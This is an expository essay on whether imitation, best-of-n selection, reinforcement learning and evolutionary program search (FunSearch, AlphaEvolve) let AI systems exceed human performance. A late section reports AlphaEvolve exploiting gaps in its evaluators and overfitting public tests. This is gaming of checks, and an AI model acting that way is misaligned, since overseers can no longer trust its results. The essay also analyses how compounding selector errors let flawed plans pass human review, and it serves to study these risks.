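A crowd may still know things that none of its members knows alone. For example, a cryptographer and a lawyer can work out together whether a ban on exporting an algorithm is legal. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied whether an imitator can combine knowledge this way. Several of them had worked on the chess paper, so the study extends the same group's work and is not an independent replication.

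Researchers invented a world of fictional people, places and facts, and created simulated experts who each knew part of it. They then trained small language models on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and got the rest wrong in different ways, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at zero temperature, but at a temperature of 1 it was only about as accurate as a single expert. The jury theorem works best under these conditions because the researchers made the experts' errors independent.

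In a second experiment, the experts specialized. Each knew between 1 and 10 per cent of the facts on average, concentrated in particular subjects, and wrote mostly about those subjects. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. The proof that plain imitation can't beat the best expert assumes that all experts contribute equally on every question, so it doesn't apply here. If lawyers write most of the text about law, their votes already have more weight in the training data, and a model that copies the data benefits from this.

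The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask which river runs through a person's birthplace, when one expert knew the town and another knew the river. The model got 34 per cent of the questions right, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing rules. When it wrote down the intermediate step first, it got more than 60 per cent. A model that imitates a crowd can therefore answer questions that no member of the crowd could, although somebody knew each of the facts it needed. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

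A vote can lose knowledge that only a few members have. If one draft in a thousand contains a better way to find leaks, a competent engineer who reads 3,000 drafts will probably find it, but a vote will reject it however many drafts the system writes. That is probably why submitting the largest clusters first did no better than random choice at the 2025 programming olympiad. This preference for common answers also makes voting safer than best-of-n sampling with a poor selector, since a disastrous answer that the proposer writes once in a million attempts will almost never beat a sensible one it writes often. Voting can make a system perform as well as its members would if they made no mistakes, and sometimes as well as they could by pooling their facts. To adopt an idea that most of them would overlook, the system needs a selector that can recognize the idea when only one draft contains it.

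## What reinforcement learning reaches that sampling does not

A selector that can recognize a rare idea still needs a batch of drafts that contains it, and generating drafts takes compute. Reinforcement learning changes the proposer so that such ideas come up often. Its supporters believe it also reaches ideas that no practical number of samples would include, while sceptics think it mostly finds what sampling would have found, using less compute. The supporters' best-known example comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory.

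### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. According to *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's account of the project, the program learned how people play from thousands of expert games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. One neural network, the policy network, proposed moves, and another, the value network, predicted the winner. Silver (2016) reports that the networks, without searching through future moves, played about as well as the best earlier Go programs, which had reached only amateur strength.

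Google estimated that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. By the sampling formula, a system that drew from a perfect model of human players would need about 23,000 samples to have a 90 per cent chance of including that move.

Drawing that many samples is feasible, but unnecessary for a single move. After 36 moves, about 325 points on the board are free, so a program could list every legal move and judge each one once. The difficulty with move 37 alone was recognizing that it was good. Sampling's limited reach becomes a serious problem when a plan depends on several such moves, since three of them would come up together once in 10¹² samples.

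AlphaGo judged moves by searching through possible continuations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its successor's version of this search in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The search repeatedly explores the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Before the search has tried either move, one with a P of 1 in 10,000 gets 1/3,000 of the bonus of one with a P of 30 per cent. The search therefore rarely explores an unlikely move unless its evaluations are excellent. Bailey concludes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have had a very high value to overcome the low probability that a human would choose it.

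Much of that value came from the value network, which had learned to predict who wins when the policy network plays itself. It did not use any human judgment of the move. If a selection-only system had offered the same 325 moves to a panel of professionals, the recognition limit would probably have led them to pick a different one, because move 37, by Google DeepMind's account, went against centuries of received wisdom.

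Google DeepMind gives the same odds of 1 in 10,000 to move 78, Lee's winning move in the fourth game, yet Lee found it during play. The estimate presumably describes what strong players do in general, whereas Lee was thinking hard about one position. So people can still come up with ideas that have a low probability under a model of human players. A proposer that imitated Lee's thinking as well as his moves might produce such ideas far more often.

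### Self-play against human games

AlphaGo combined imitation, reinforcement learning and search, so its victory doesn't show how much each contributed. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, allows a cleaner comparison because it trained without human games. It began by playing random moves. For each move, it ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds and usually found a much better move than the network's first guess. The developers trained the network to give more probability to the moves the search ranked highest and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network then guided the next searches.

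In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Both players searched ahead in a similar way, so the experiment compares imitation plus search with self-play plus search. The researchers had warned that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained with it.

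The human-trained network also evaluated positions during its own search, and it had learned this from human games too. Self-play therefore improved both the proposer and the selector. Nobody tested the human-trained proposer with AlphaGo Zero's evaluations, which would have helped show how much of the improvement came from better selection.

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, always playing its most probable move, the same network reached 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion 5–0. Under the usual rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. Even after this reinforcement learning, most of the strength that took the program past human champions appeared only when it compared many possibilities before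 moving.

A program that starts from human games can still surpass human players if it then trains by self-play. AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games, beat leading professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, so learning from human games may have weakened Master, but both programs were stronger than the professionals.

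AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered corner sequences that professionals had developed, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Scientific American quotes a blog post in which Silver and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, say the program is strong because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

### The pass@k dispute

Many developers expected reinforcement learning to do the same for language models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after the training. In the training they studied, a model earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct or its program passes every test, and 0 otherwise. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, for growing k. This shows what each model could achieve with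 a perfect selector.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models did much better than the base models. As the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens and hundreds, the base models overtook them on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On Minerva, a set of hard quantitative questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 per cent at k = 128. Two other trained models started almost 30 per cent ahead on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, but lost that lead too.

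A made-up example shows how curves can cross like this. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance per attempt of solving each problem in a set. Training raises the chance to 60 per cent on four fifths of the problems and reduces it to zero on the rest. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 48 per cent of them, against 5 per cent for the base model. With 128 attempts, the base model solves nearly all of them, but the trained model cannot solve more than 80 per cent.

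Yue and colleagues found something similar when they compared which problems models solved before and after training. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model likelier to produce solutions it could already produce.

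If they are right, a developer could get the same solutions by selecting among the base model's samples, but would need more of them. A problem that the base model solves once in 100 attempts needs about 230 samples for a 90 per cent chance of success. If training raises the success rate to one in five, 11 samples are enough.

But the comparison gives the base model a large advantage by assuming a perfect selector. Programming problems come with tests that can pick out a correct sample, but a mathematics student who already had the answer key wouldn't need the samples. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to explore what a model can do, not to measure its practical usefulness. The selectors developers have recover much less. In one case, a reward model choosing among 8,192 answers was right only about a third of the time. Reinforcement learning needs a checker too, but only for the training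 problems. The trained model then answers new problems without one, and the chief engineer, who has no answer key for leaking pipes, might value that more than a wider range of plans.

Lucky guesses could also inflate the base model's score. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and the curves still crossed. They also read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. Leaving aside one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six problems, and the trained model to four of six. With so few problems, these checks show little more than that guessing does not explain the whole result.

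Another part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They had the base model score the trained model's answers by *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its words. The answers scored as unsurprising, so the researchers infer that the base model already contained all of the trained model's reasoning. But an average can hide a single surprising step. In a solution of 1,000 words, one decisive word to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1 per cent. The test would therefore miss an answer that depended on the equivalent of move 37. It also covered only two problems.

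The claim that training narrows what a model can do is also less well supported than the claim that it adds little. Yue and colleagues ran six reinforcement-learning algorithms under the same conditions. On new problems of the same kind, the trained models scored between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent at k = 256, compared with 69.1 for the base model. On MATH500, a set of 500 school-competition problems, all six beat the base model by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Narrowing did appear when one of the algorithms ran for longer. Between steps 150 and 450, its single-attempt score on the new problems rose from 25.1 to 28.3 per cent, while its score at k = 256 fell from 68.3 to 63.9.

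These models were small by current standards, and their training was short. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would take a model beyond what its base model can reach. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than o1-ioi could have with a perfect selector, which suggests that it might, although o3 also had newer data.

A strong base model also doesn't prove much about imitating people. In one programming comparison, the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning. Even the untuned models showed patterns that are rare in finished human writing. When asked how many of a town's 900 residents owned all four of certain items, a 7-billion-parameter base model produced a negative number, identified the mistake, failed again, identified that mistake too, and then reached the right answer, 73. It may have learned this pattern from people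 thinking aloud online or from text that other models wrote.

Yue and colleagues did find that a small mathematics model trained to imitate long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they tested. Imitation expanded what the small model could do because the model it copied was stronger, but this doesn't explain how the stronger model became strong.

### Problems the starting model never solves

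Reinforcement learning on a language model begins with sampling, so it faces a reach limit of its own. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work this out for GRPO, an algorithm that several of these studies use. GRPO has the model attempt a problem several times, and it scores each attempt by how far its reward differs from the group's average:

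advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards and their average are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, however long the training lasts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ. For 16 attempts and a p of 1 in 10,000, that is about 0.16 per cent.

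Go doesn't have this problem, which may explain part of the difference between AlphaGo Zero and the models that Yue and colleagues studied. One side wins every game of self-play, so even two players who move at random produce moves to reinforce. Yue and colleagues offer another, compatible explanation. A language model can write so many things that training has to start from a model that already writes sensibly, and almost any sample very different from that model's usual output is nonsense and gets no reward.

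Developers can supply a signal by giving partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of programming puzzles that tests whether a model can learn to do something it couldn't do before. Some of the puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in training. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence of colours.

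The starting model, with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary training on pass or fail did not help. The researchers then rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed. The model improved at first but stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. So they used partial credit only at the start of training, then switched back to pass or fail. For about 450 more steps the model solved less than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Then it suddenly found a working method, and by the end it solved essentially all of the 100 test puzzles.

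Sun and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover strategies the starting model couldn't carry out, and it is better evidence than a higher score on familiar problems. But failing all 128 attempts at a puzzle doesn't prove that the model can't solve it. The 12,800 failures across 100 puzzles suggest an average success rate below about 1 in 4,300. Sampling can use far more attempts than that, and AlphaCode drew up to a million programs for each problem. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, plain sampling would have a 90 per cent chance of solving a puzzle in 23,000 draws, the same number as for move 37.

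Training would still take fewer attempts than sampling for anyone with many puzzles to solve. At the study's usual setting of 768 attempts per step, 450 steps take about 350,000 attempts, which is what sampling would need for 15 puzzles at that rate. After that, the trained model solves each new puzzle on the first or second try. If the true rate were one in a billion, sampling would not have been an option at all. The experiment doesn't show which of these cases is true.

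DELTA's training also used partial credit, which the sampled model never received. A selection-only system could use the same test cases to pick the most promising program, but it could then only submit that program, not improve it. A fairer comparison for DELTA's training would be a system that keeps improving the program with the best partial score, as evolutionary search does.

The starting model already differed somewhat from an imitator of people, because its developers had trained it to follow instructions. What it learned in DELTA also had limits. Sun and colleagues tested models on programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models that had practised with rotating containers and rotating objects separately improved on puzzles that combined them. They kept failing on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the ball repeat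 its path forever. Silver and Sutton had this kind of step in mind when they wrote about moving from one physics to the next, and reinforcement learning didn't produce it here.

Sun and colleagues cite ProRL as earlier evidence for the optimists. ProRL continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and improved a model's results on puzzles made from grids of letters, where the base model had done poorly. Sun and colleagues add that such projects train on large mixtures of tasks, which makes it hard to tell why a model improved. They also report the same sudden jump as in Manufactoria with other models and kinds of problem.

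Cai and colleagues tried a small amount of teaching instead of partial credit. For each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they sampled 256 answers to each training problem, with three random seeds, to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these. The researchers trained the smaller model on those solutions, ran GRPO on a range of problems suited to its new level, and repeated the cycle twice more.

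The new procedure raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, averaged over two years of the AIME and MATH500, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The five models had originally left 538 problems unsolved between them after 256 attempts each. The new procedure solved 226 of those, but 350 problems were unsolved at the end, including 38 that had been solved before.

The effect of ordinary training varied widely around its average. It lowered one Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent, but raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME from 12.2 to 36.7, above the taught version's. The Qwen3-8B result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reinforcement learning can't expand a model's range. But the 2025 AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than three points.

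Cai and colleagues call the teaching small and targeted, and it used only 20 to 43 solutions per round. But they didn't run the procedure without the teacher's solutions, or with the solutions but without reinforcement learning, so nobody knows which part was responsible for the result. An unsolved problem also isn't necessarily an impossible one, because by their own calculation 256 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of just over 1 per cent.

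If the worked solutions mattered most, that is encouraging for selection. An overseer who can't find a good plan among a million drafts might do better to write or commission a few dozen examples of the kind of thinking she wants, which would improve the proposer by imitation alone. But no one can write such examples for a problem that no one has solved.

### Mistakes that every sample shares

Selection can help only if the samples differ in quality, and good imitation may remove those differences. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a test in which a model reads the settings and logs of a failed computing job and works out what went wrong. A program grades each answer, with partial credit. Sagtani and Garg trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,200 correct answers, then measured what reinforcement learning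 added.

On the hard set, the untrained model scored 0.309 out of 1. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 0.325, and imitating the correct answers raised it to 0.828. Reinforcement learning after imitation brought it to 0.830, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. On differently worded problems, reinforcement learning after imitation added about 0.3 of a percentage point, barely enough to distinguish from chance.

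Sagtani and Garg sampled three answers per problem from the imitating model and examined the problems on which it still fell short of full marks. All three answers earned the same score on 95 of 160 such problems in the hard set and 89 of 163 in the other set. The researchers infer that this usually happened because the model missed the same thing each time. GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers with equal scores, and a selector would gain nothing by picking the best of the three. They offer this lack of signal only as a hypothesis about why reinforcement learning added so little.

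Three samples are too few to rule out a rare success. If the model had a 1 per cent chance of producing a better answer, all three would miss it 97 per cent of the time, but a developer drawing thousands would easily find it. On the other 65 problems in the hard set, the scores did differ, so there was a better answer to select. The setting also favoured imitation over reinforcement learning, because the model copied flawless answers that a program had generated for the same sort of problem, while reinforcement learning ran for only 60 steps. Human demonstrators make mistakes that vary from day to day, which would leave both selection and reinforcement learning more to improve. The result is most worrying for a utility with a good proposer, trained on its best engineers' plans, whose remaining errors are ones that all of those engineers would make.

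## Repeating the selection: bootstrapping, retraining and evolutionary search

Most arguments for a ceiling concern a single round of selection. One reply is that a single round has a ceiling but repeated rounds do not, because a developer can use the outputs selected in one round to improve the next. The next round might have a better-informed overseer, a retrained proposer, or a prompt containing the best candidates so far. Any of these goes beyond a strict selection-only system, because the selected outputs shape later ones.

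### A better overseer in each round

Christiano's version of the reply is bootstrapping, in which each system helps people oversee the next. The best-known form is *iterated distillation and amplification*. Suppose a model can answer simple questions about water networks as well as a junior engineer can. In the amplification step, the chief engineer splits a harder question into ten parts, gives each part to a copy of the model and assembles the answers. This is slow, so in the *distillation* step developers train a second model to produce the assembled answers directly. The chief engineer then takes on harder questions with copies of the second model. If the training worked perfectly, after six rounds one answer would replace a million consultations of the first model.

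The scheme is meant to address the recognition limit. If an overseer's assistants can explain an unfamiliar plan, check its calculations and look for flaws, she can judge proposals that she couldn't judge alone.

Each new model can learn either to imitate the assisted engineer or to earn her highest rating. Imitation leads towards a huge organization whose members each answer a small question with help from others, which people can at least picture. Training on ratings again leads the model to search for whatever she overrates, and in later rounds her assistants will have been trained the same way. Developers might need to train on ratings anyway, because nobody knows whether people can divide every hard problem into parts they can handle.

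Byrnes doubts that any of this would work very well, mainly because a frozen imitator can't copy how people learn when they build new fields. But retraining between rounds changes the model's parameters, so the objection doesn't clearly apply. A commenter under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* suggested a similar process, in which a model would work something out within its prompt and write training text about it, and developers would train the next model on that text and repeat. The commenter noted that retraining from scratch is increasingly expensive, and that repeatedly updating one model tends to make it lose earlier abilities.

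Byrnes replied that such a system might or might not exist. If it worked, he wrote, the learning would come from the training loop and not from imitation. Repeated retraining might therefore still lead to better than human performance, but this would not reassure someone who chose imitation for its safety.

### Ten rounds of best-of-2

The simplest way to retrain a proposer by selection is to train it to reproduce its own best-of-2 outputs, then do the same with the retrained model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BOND* that best-of-n sampling from a best-of-n system is the same as best-of-n² sampling from the original, so M rounds give best-of-nᴹ. If each round of training were perfect, ten rounds of best-of-2 would equal best-of-1,024 from the original model, and twenty would equal best-of-n with n of about a million.

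This saves a great deal of computation. A utility that uses best-of-1,024 generates 1,024 plans for every question. Suppose its developers instead run ten rounds on 10,000 practice questions, drawing two answers per question in each round. They generate 200,000 answers, and the final model then needs only one draw per question. After about 200 questions, this approach has used fewer samples in total than best-of-1,024, though the training itself takes additional computation.

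But ten perfect rounds find nothing that picking the best of 1,024 samples from the original model would have missed. Each round at most doubles the probability of any output, so a derivation that the original model writes once in 10²⁰ attempts would still appear only about once in 10¹⁷ attempts after ten rounds.

Repetition can do better if the model generalizes from the selected outputs. In the derivation with 20 unfamiliar steps, the model gets each step right one time in ten, so an average attempt has 2 right steps. If the selector can count the right steps in an incomplete attempt, it can pick the better of two attempts, which has about 2.7 on average. A model that copied the selected outputs exactly would also copy which right steps occurred together. If retraining instead makes the model get each step right a little more often, about 14 per cent of the time, its next attempts combine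 right steps from different earlier attempts. After ten rounds of selection and retraining, the model gets each step right nearly two thirds of the time, and after twenty it writes the whole derivation almost every time. With exact copying, the chance of writing the whole derivation after twenty rounds would be about one in 100 trillion.

Like the training on the Manufactoria puzzles, this works only if the selector gives partial credit.

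### A working example

Sessa and colleagues built such a system. They give three reasons not to train directly on best-of-n with a large n. Sampling takes too much computation, errors in estimating how an output ranks among the others matter more, and selecting with too large an n eventually exploits flaws in the reward model. Repeating the training with a small n addresses the first two problems.

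They first tested the method on writing short summaries. Models trained only on best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 outputs from the original model soon stopped improving, sooner when n was smaller. When they repeated the procedure with n at 2 or 4 and replaced the model they sampled from after every 1,000 training steps, scores kept rising.

For Gemma, Google's family of open models, the researchers used a version that needs less compute, with three samples per prompt. Two come from an average of the model's recent versions and one from the current model. Training pushes the current model towards the better of the first two samples and penalizes its own sample if it is worse than both. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, the reward rose continuously. At the same distance from the original model, the reward was higher than with any of four settings of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.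 The researchers also report better results in side-by-side comparisons and on public benchmarks.

So repeating the selection works in practice, at least for a while. But these experiments mostly measure the score that training was raising, and they don't show whether the model surpassed the people it learned from.

Repeated selection is closely related to reinforcement learning. Sessa and colleagues call their method a reinforcement learning algorithm, and they prove that best-of-n sampling gives the same distribution of outputs as an ideal version of ordinary reinforcement learning with a particular reward. Apart from a small correction for duplicate outputs, the reward is the logarithm of the share of the original model's outputs that an answer equals or beats. The penalty for departing from the original model has a weight of 1/(n − 1), which is 1 for one round of best-of-2 and 1/1,023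 for ten rounds, equivalent to best-of-1,024.

The researchers link their method to iterated amplification because it uses extra computation to generate several answers, then trains the model on the best one. In Christiano's scheme, however, the overseer also improves, while here the reward model stays the same. Repetition therefore extends the range of answers the proposer can produce without improving the selector's ability to recognize good ones. In the earlier example of a flawed reward model, extra samples began to do harm at about 3,000, and twelve rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to 4,096 samples.

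### FunSearch

A system can also change the winning candidates between rounds without retraining anything. FunSearch did this with short computer programs (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*).

Its main test was the cap set problem, which generalizes a question about the card game Set. Every card in the game has four features with three possible values each, and players look for three cards that are all alike or all different on each feature. The problem asks for the most cards that can be on the table without any such trio. With four features the answer is 20. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six features, and with eight there are far too many possible collections to check.

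The researchers wrote a short program that starts with an empty collection and adds points (the equivalent of cards) in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a trio. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities. An evaluator runs the whole program and scores it by the number of points in the finished collection. The system throws away programs that crash, take too long or produce an invalid result.

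Each new prompt contains two earlier programs, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, followed by the opening line of version 2, which the model completes. The system usually picks high-scoring, short programs for the prompt. It also keeps several separate populations of programs. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the populations and restarts each of them from the best program in a surviving population, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a single idea.

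FunSearch found a collection of 512 points for eight features. The previous record, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), was 496. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used about a million samples from a fast, fairly weak language model. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, so luck played a part.

People did some of the work on the related question of how fast the largest collection grows as features are added. Mathematicians had shown that, in the long run, each extra feature multiplies the size by at least 2.2180 and at most 2.756. One of FunSearch's programs raised the lower figure to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it treated the features in four symmetrical groups of three. They restricted the search to collections with this kind of symmetry and reached 2.2202, which they call the largest improvement in 20 years, though it is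 still far below 2.756.

The method also worked on the practical problem of packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when each must be placed as it arrives. On a test with 100,000 items, the usual rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, used 3.79 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.03 per cent more. It fills a bin only when the fit is very tight and otherwise leaves a larger space, which avoids gaps too small for later items.

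FunSearch is better evidence against a ceiling near the human level than any of the programming contests. Its model was trained on general text and a large body of code, and never learned from the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard the model as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. Together, the model, an exact evaluator and many rounds were enough to beat the best result mathematicians had found, though the researchers supplied the evaluator, the surrounding program and the insight about symmetry.

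### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that can rewrite whole files of code instead of one function of up to 20 lines. It uses stronger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and gives them more information, including research papers and the results of earlier attempts. It needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch needed millions, probably because of the stronger models and the extra information. The system puts each candidate through increasingly hard tests, so it spends little time on bad ones.

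The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Its most widely known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49.

Some of its programs came from a long chain of selected changes. One example in Google DeepMind (2025) took 15, affecting how a neural network is initialized, what it minimizes and how it learns. As with stepwise selection, making the changes one at a time takes far fewer attempts than making them all at once, if the evaluator can detect that each intermediate program is an improvement.

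*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer to most of them, improved on several and failed to match the record on others. One improvement was for Kakeya sets, which are collections of points that contain a line in every direction. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction differed only in a small part of the space from one in a published paper, which the researchers hadn't given it.

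They conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at results that were already within reach of current mathematics, but for which nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. This fits Byrnes's view that a language model is far better at recombining familiar ideas than at inventing unfamiliar ones. It also shows that recombination alone can take a system past the best published human work.

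AlphaEvolve's results depended on human help and on variety among the candidates. On one problem, it found only weak constructions until the researchers told it that a better size was possible, and then it reached that size. Subject experts always got better results than other users. Runs that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because the cheaper models made different suggestions.

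### Later systems

Other groups have built similar systems. *X-evolve* (2025) raised FunSearch's figure from 2.2202 to 2.2203. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source program, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* warns that newer models may have seen FunSearch's record program in training, so a later system that also finds 512 points may only be repeating it.

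*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems on mathematics and programming problems, each lasting 100 rounds. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common kind of change adjusted a number in the program, though changes to its structure were more likely to raise the score. Most rounds contributed nothing to the final program, which resulted from a median of six successive changes on the mathematics problems and four on the programming ones.

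So perhaps only about five rounds in a hundred matter, and the rest are ordinary sampling. Pelleriti and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems, which suggests that the evaluator and the number of attempts account for some of those systems' success.

### Why the evaluator has to be exact

An exact evaluator makes long chains of selection possible, because each round builds on what the last one accepted. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a real improvement, and the evaluator mistakes one in 1,000 of the others for an improvement. About ten of every eleven candidates it accepts are then mistakes, and the next round starts from them. A mistake that would spoil only one answer in a single round spoils every candidate derived from it in a long search.

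FunSearch's evaluator avoids this because counting points and checking for trios requires no judgment. It also needs little enough computation to run a million times, and it can detect when one program is slightly better than another. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best on problems with such an evaluator and a small, separate part to improve. They exclude the search for proofs because it is unclear how to score a partly finished proof. Automatic evaluation also helps AlphaEvolve, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out tasks that need experiments by hand.

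Even an automatic evaluator can measure the wrong thing. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps in their checks, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only some points, a function that is negative between those points can pass. Pelleriti and colleagues tested programs on private cases after the search and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests although its public score had gone up.

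Writing a good evaluator can take longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours to set up a typical problem, but they worked on precisely stated mathematical problems, and one of the researchers had helped to build AlphaEvolve.

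The chief engineer could run the same kind of search, using a computer simulation of her pipes to evaluate plans. The simulation would be exact only about the simulated network. If it left out the cost of closing roads, a long search would probably find plans that close many roads.

### Whether the proposals are still human-like

The original reason to select among human-like proposals was that people rarely propose disasters. After many rounds, the argument that this reason still holds depends on each step being ordinary. FunSearch's model learned from code that people wrote, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that its programs therefore resemble human code, unlike those from older evolutionary methods. FunSearch also favours short programs. People can read the results and learn from them, as they did with the symmetry, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes the same point about searching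 among programs instead of raw solutions. Mathematicians have also improved on what the searches found. The University of Lille lists a variant of AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers. If a typical winner is only four to six changes away from the starting program, a person could check every change.

When a search produces a million programs, the evaluator approves each step and people read only a few of the winners, some of which are hard to understand. AlphaEvolve often writes programs that search for an answer instead of stating one. Georgiev and colleagues say that these can't easily be interpreted, although people can study the answers the programs find.

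This hardly matters for a cap set, because a list of points does nothing by itself and anyone can check it. It matters for a plan that someone will carry out, where the case against is stronger. With perfect retraining on best-of-2, a disastrous plan that the original model writes once in a million attempts could appear once in 1,000 after ten rounds, and after twenty the bound no longer limits how often it appears. This is the worst case, in which the selector always picks the disastrous plan over the alternative.

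Milder errors by the selector also build up, and they can do so without any single proposal looking strange. Suppose a tenth of engineers' plans leave out the cost of reopening roads, and the selector always prefers these plans because they look cheaper. After one round of best-of-2 with perfect retraining, 19 per cent of the model's plans have the flaw. This rises to 34 per cent after two rounds and 97 per cent after five. A human engineer might have written any one of the flawed plans, so a reviewer who asks only whether each plan looks human will pass them, even though the model now makes the mistake far more often than engineers do.

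Christiano's bootstrapping would reduce this problem if each round's assistants could find the errors that the last round's overseer missed. But assistants that learned from her approvals may miss the same errors.

Developers could also try to keep the model close to where it started. Sessa and colleagues penalize the model for moving too far from an average of its recent versions, but that average moves as the model does. The penalty therefore slows the model's drift from the original without stopping it, and in their experiments the distance from the original grew steadily as the reward rose. In the test on summaries, the scores that levelled off were those of the models that learned only from the original model's outputs.

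## Whether a ceiling would push developers to unconstrained optimization

A utility that finds its selected plans too modest can select at every step, retrain the proposer on the winners or run a long search. Each of these weakens the limit on how often a disastrous plan gets through. Some critics expect competition to push developers further, towards systems that optimize with no limit at all. Their argument has four premises:

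1. A selection-only system stops near the human level.
2. Stopping there costs something that buyers or rivals notice.
3. Developers have another method that doesn't stop there.
4. Nobody can keep a rival from using it.

If all four are true, a careful developer must drop the limit or lose its customers to a company that never had one.

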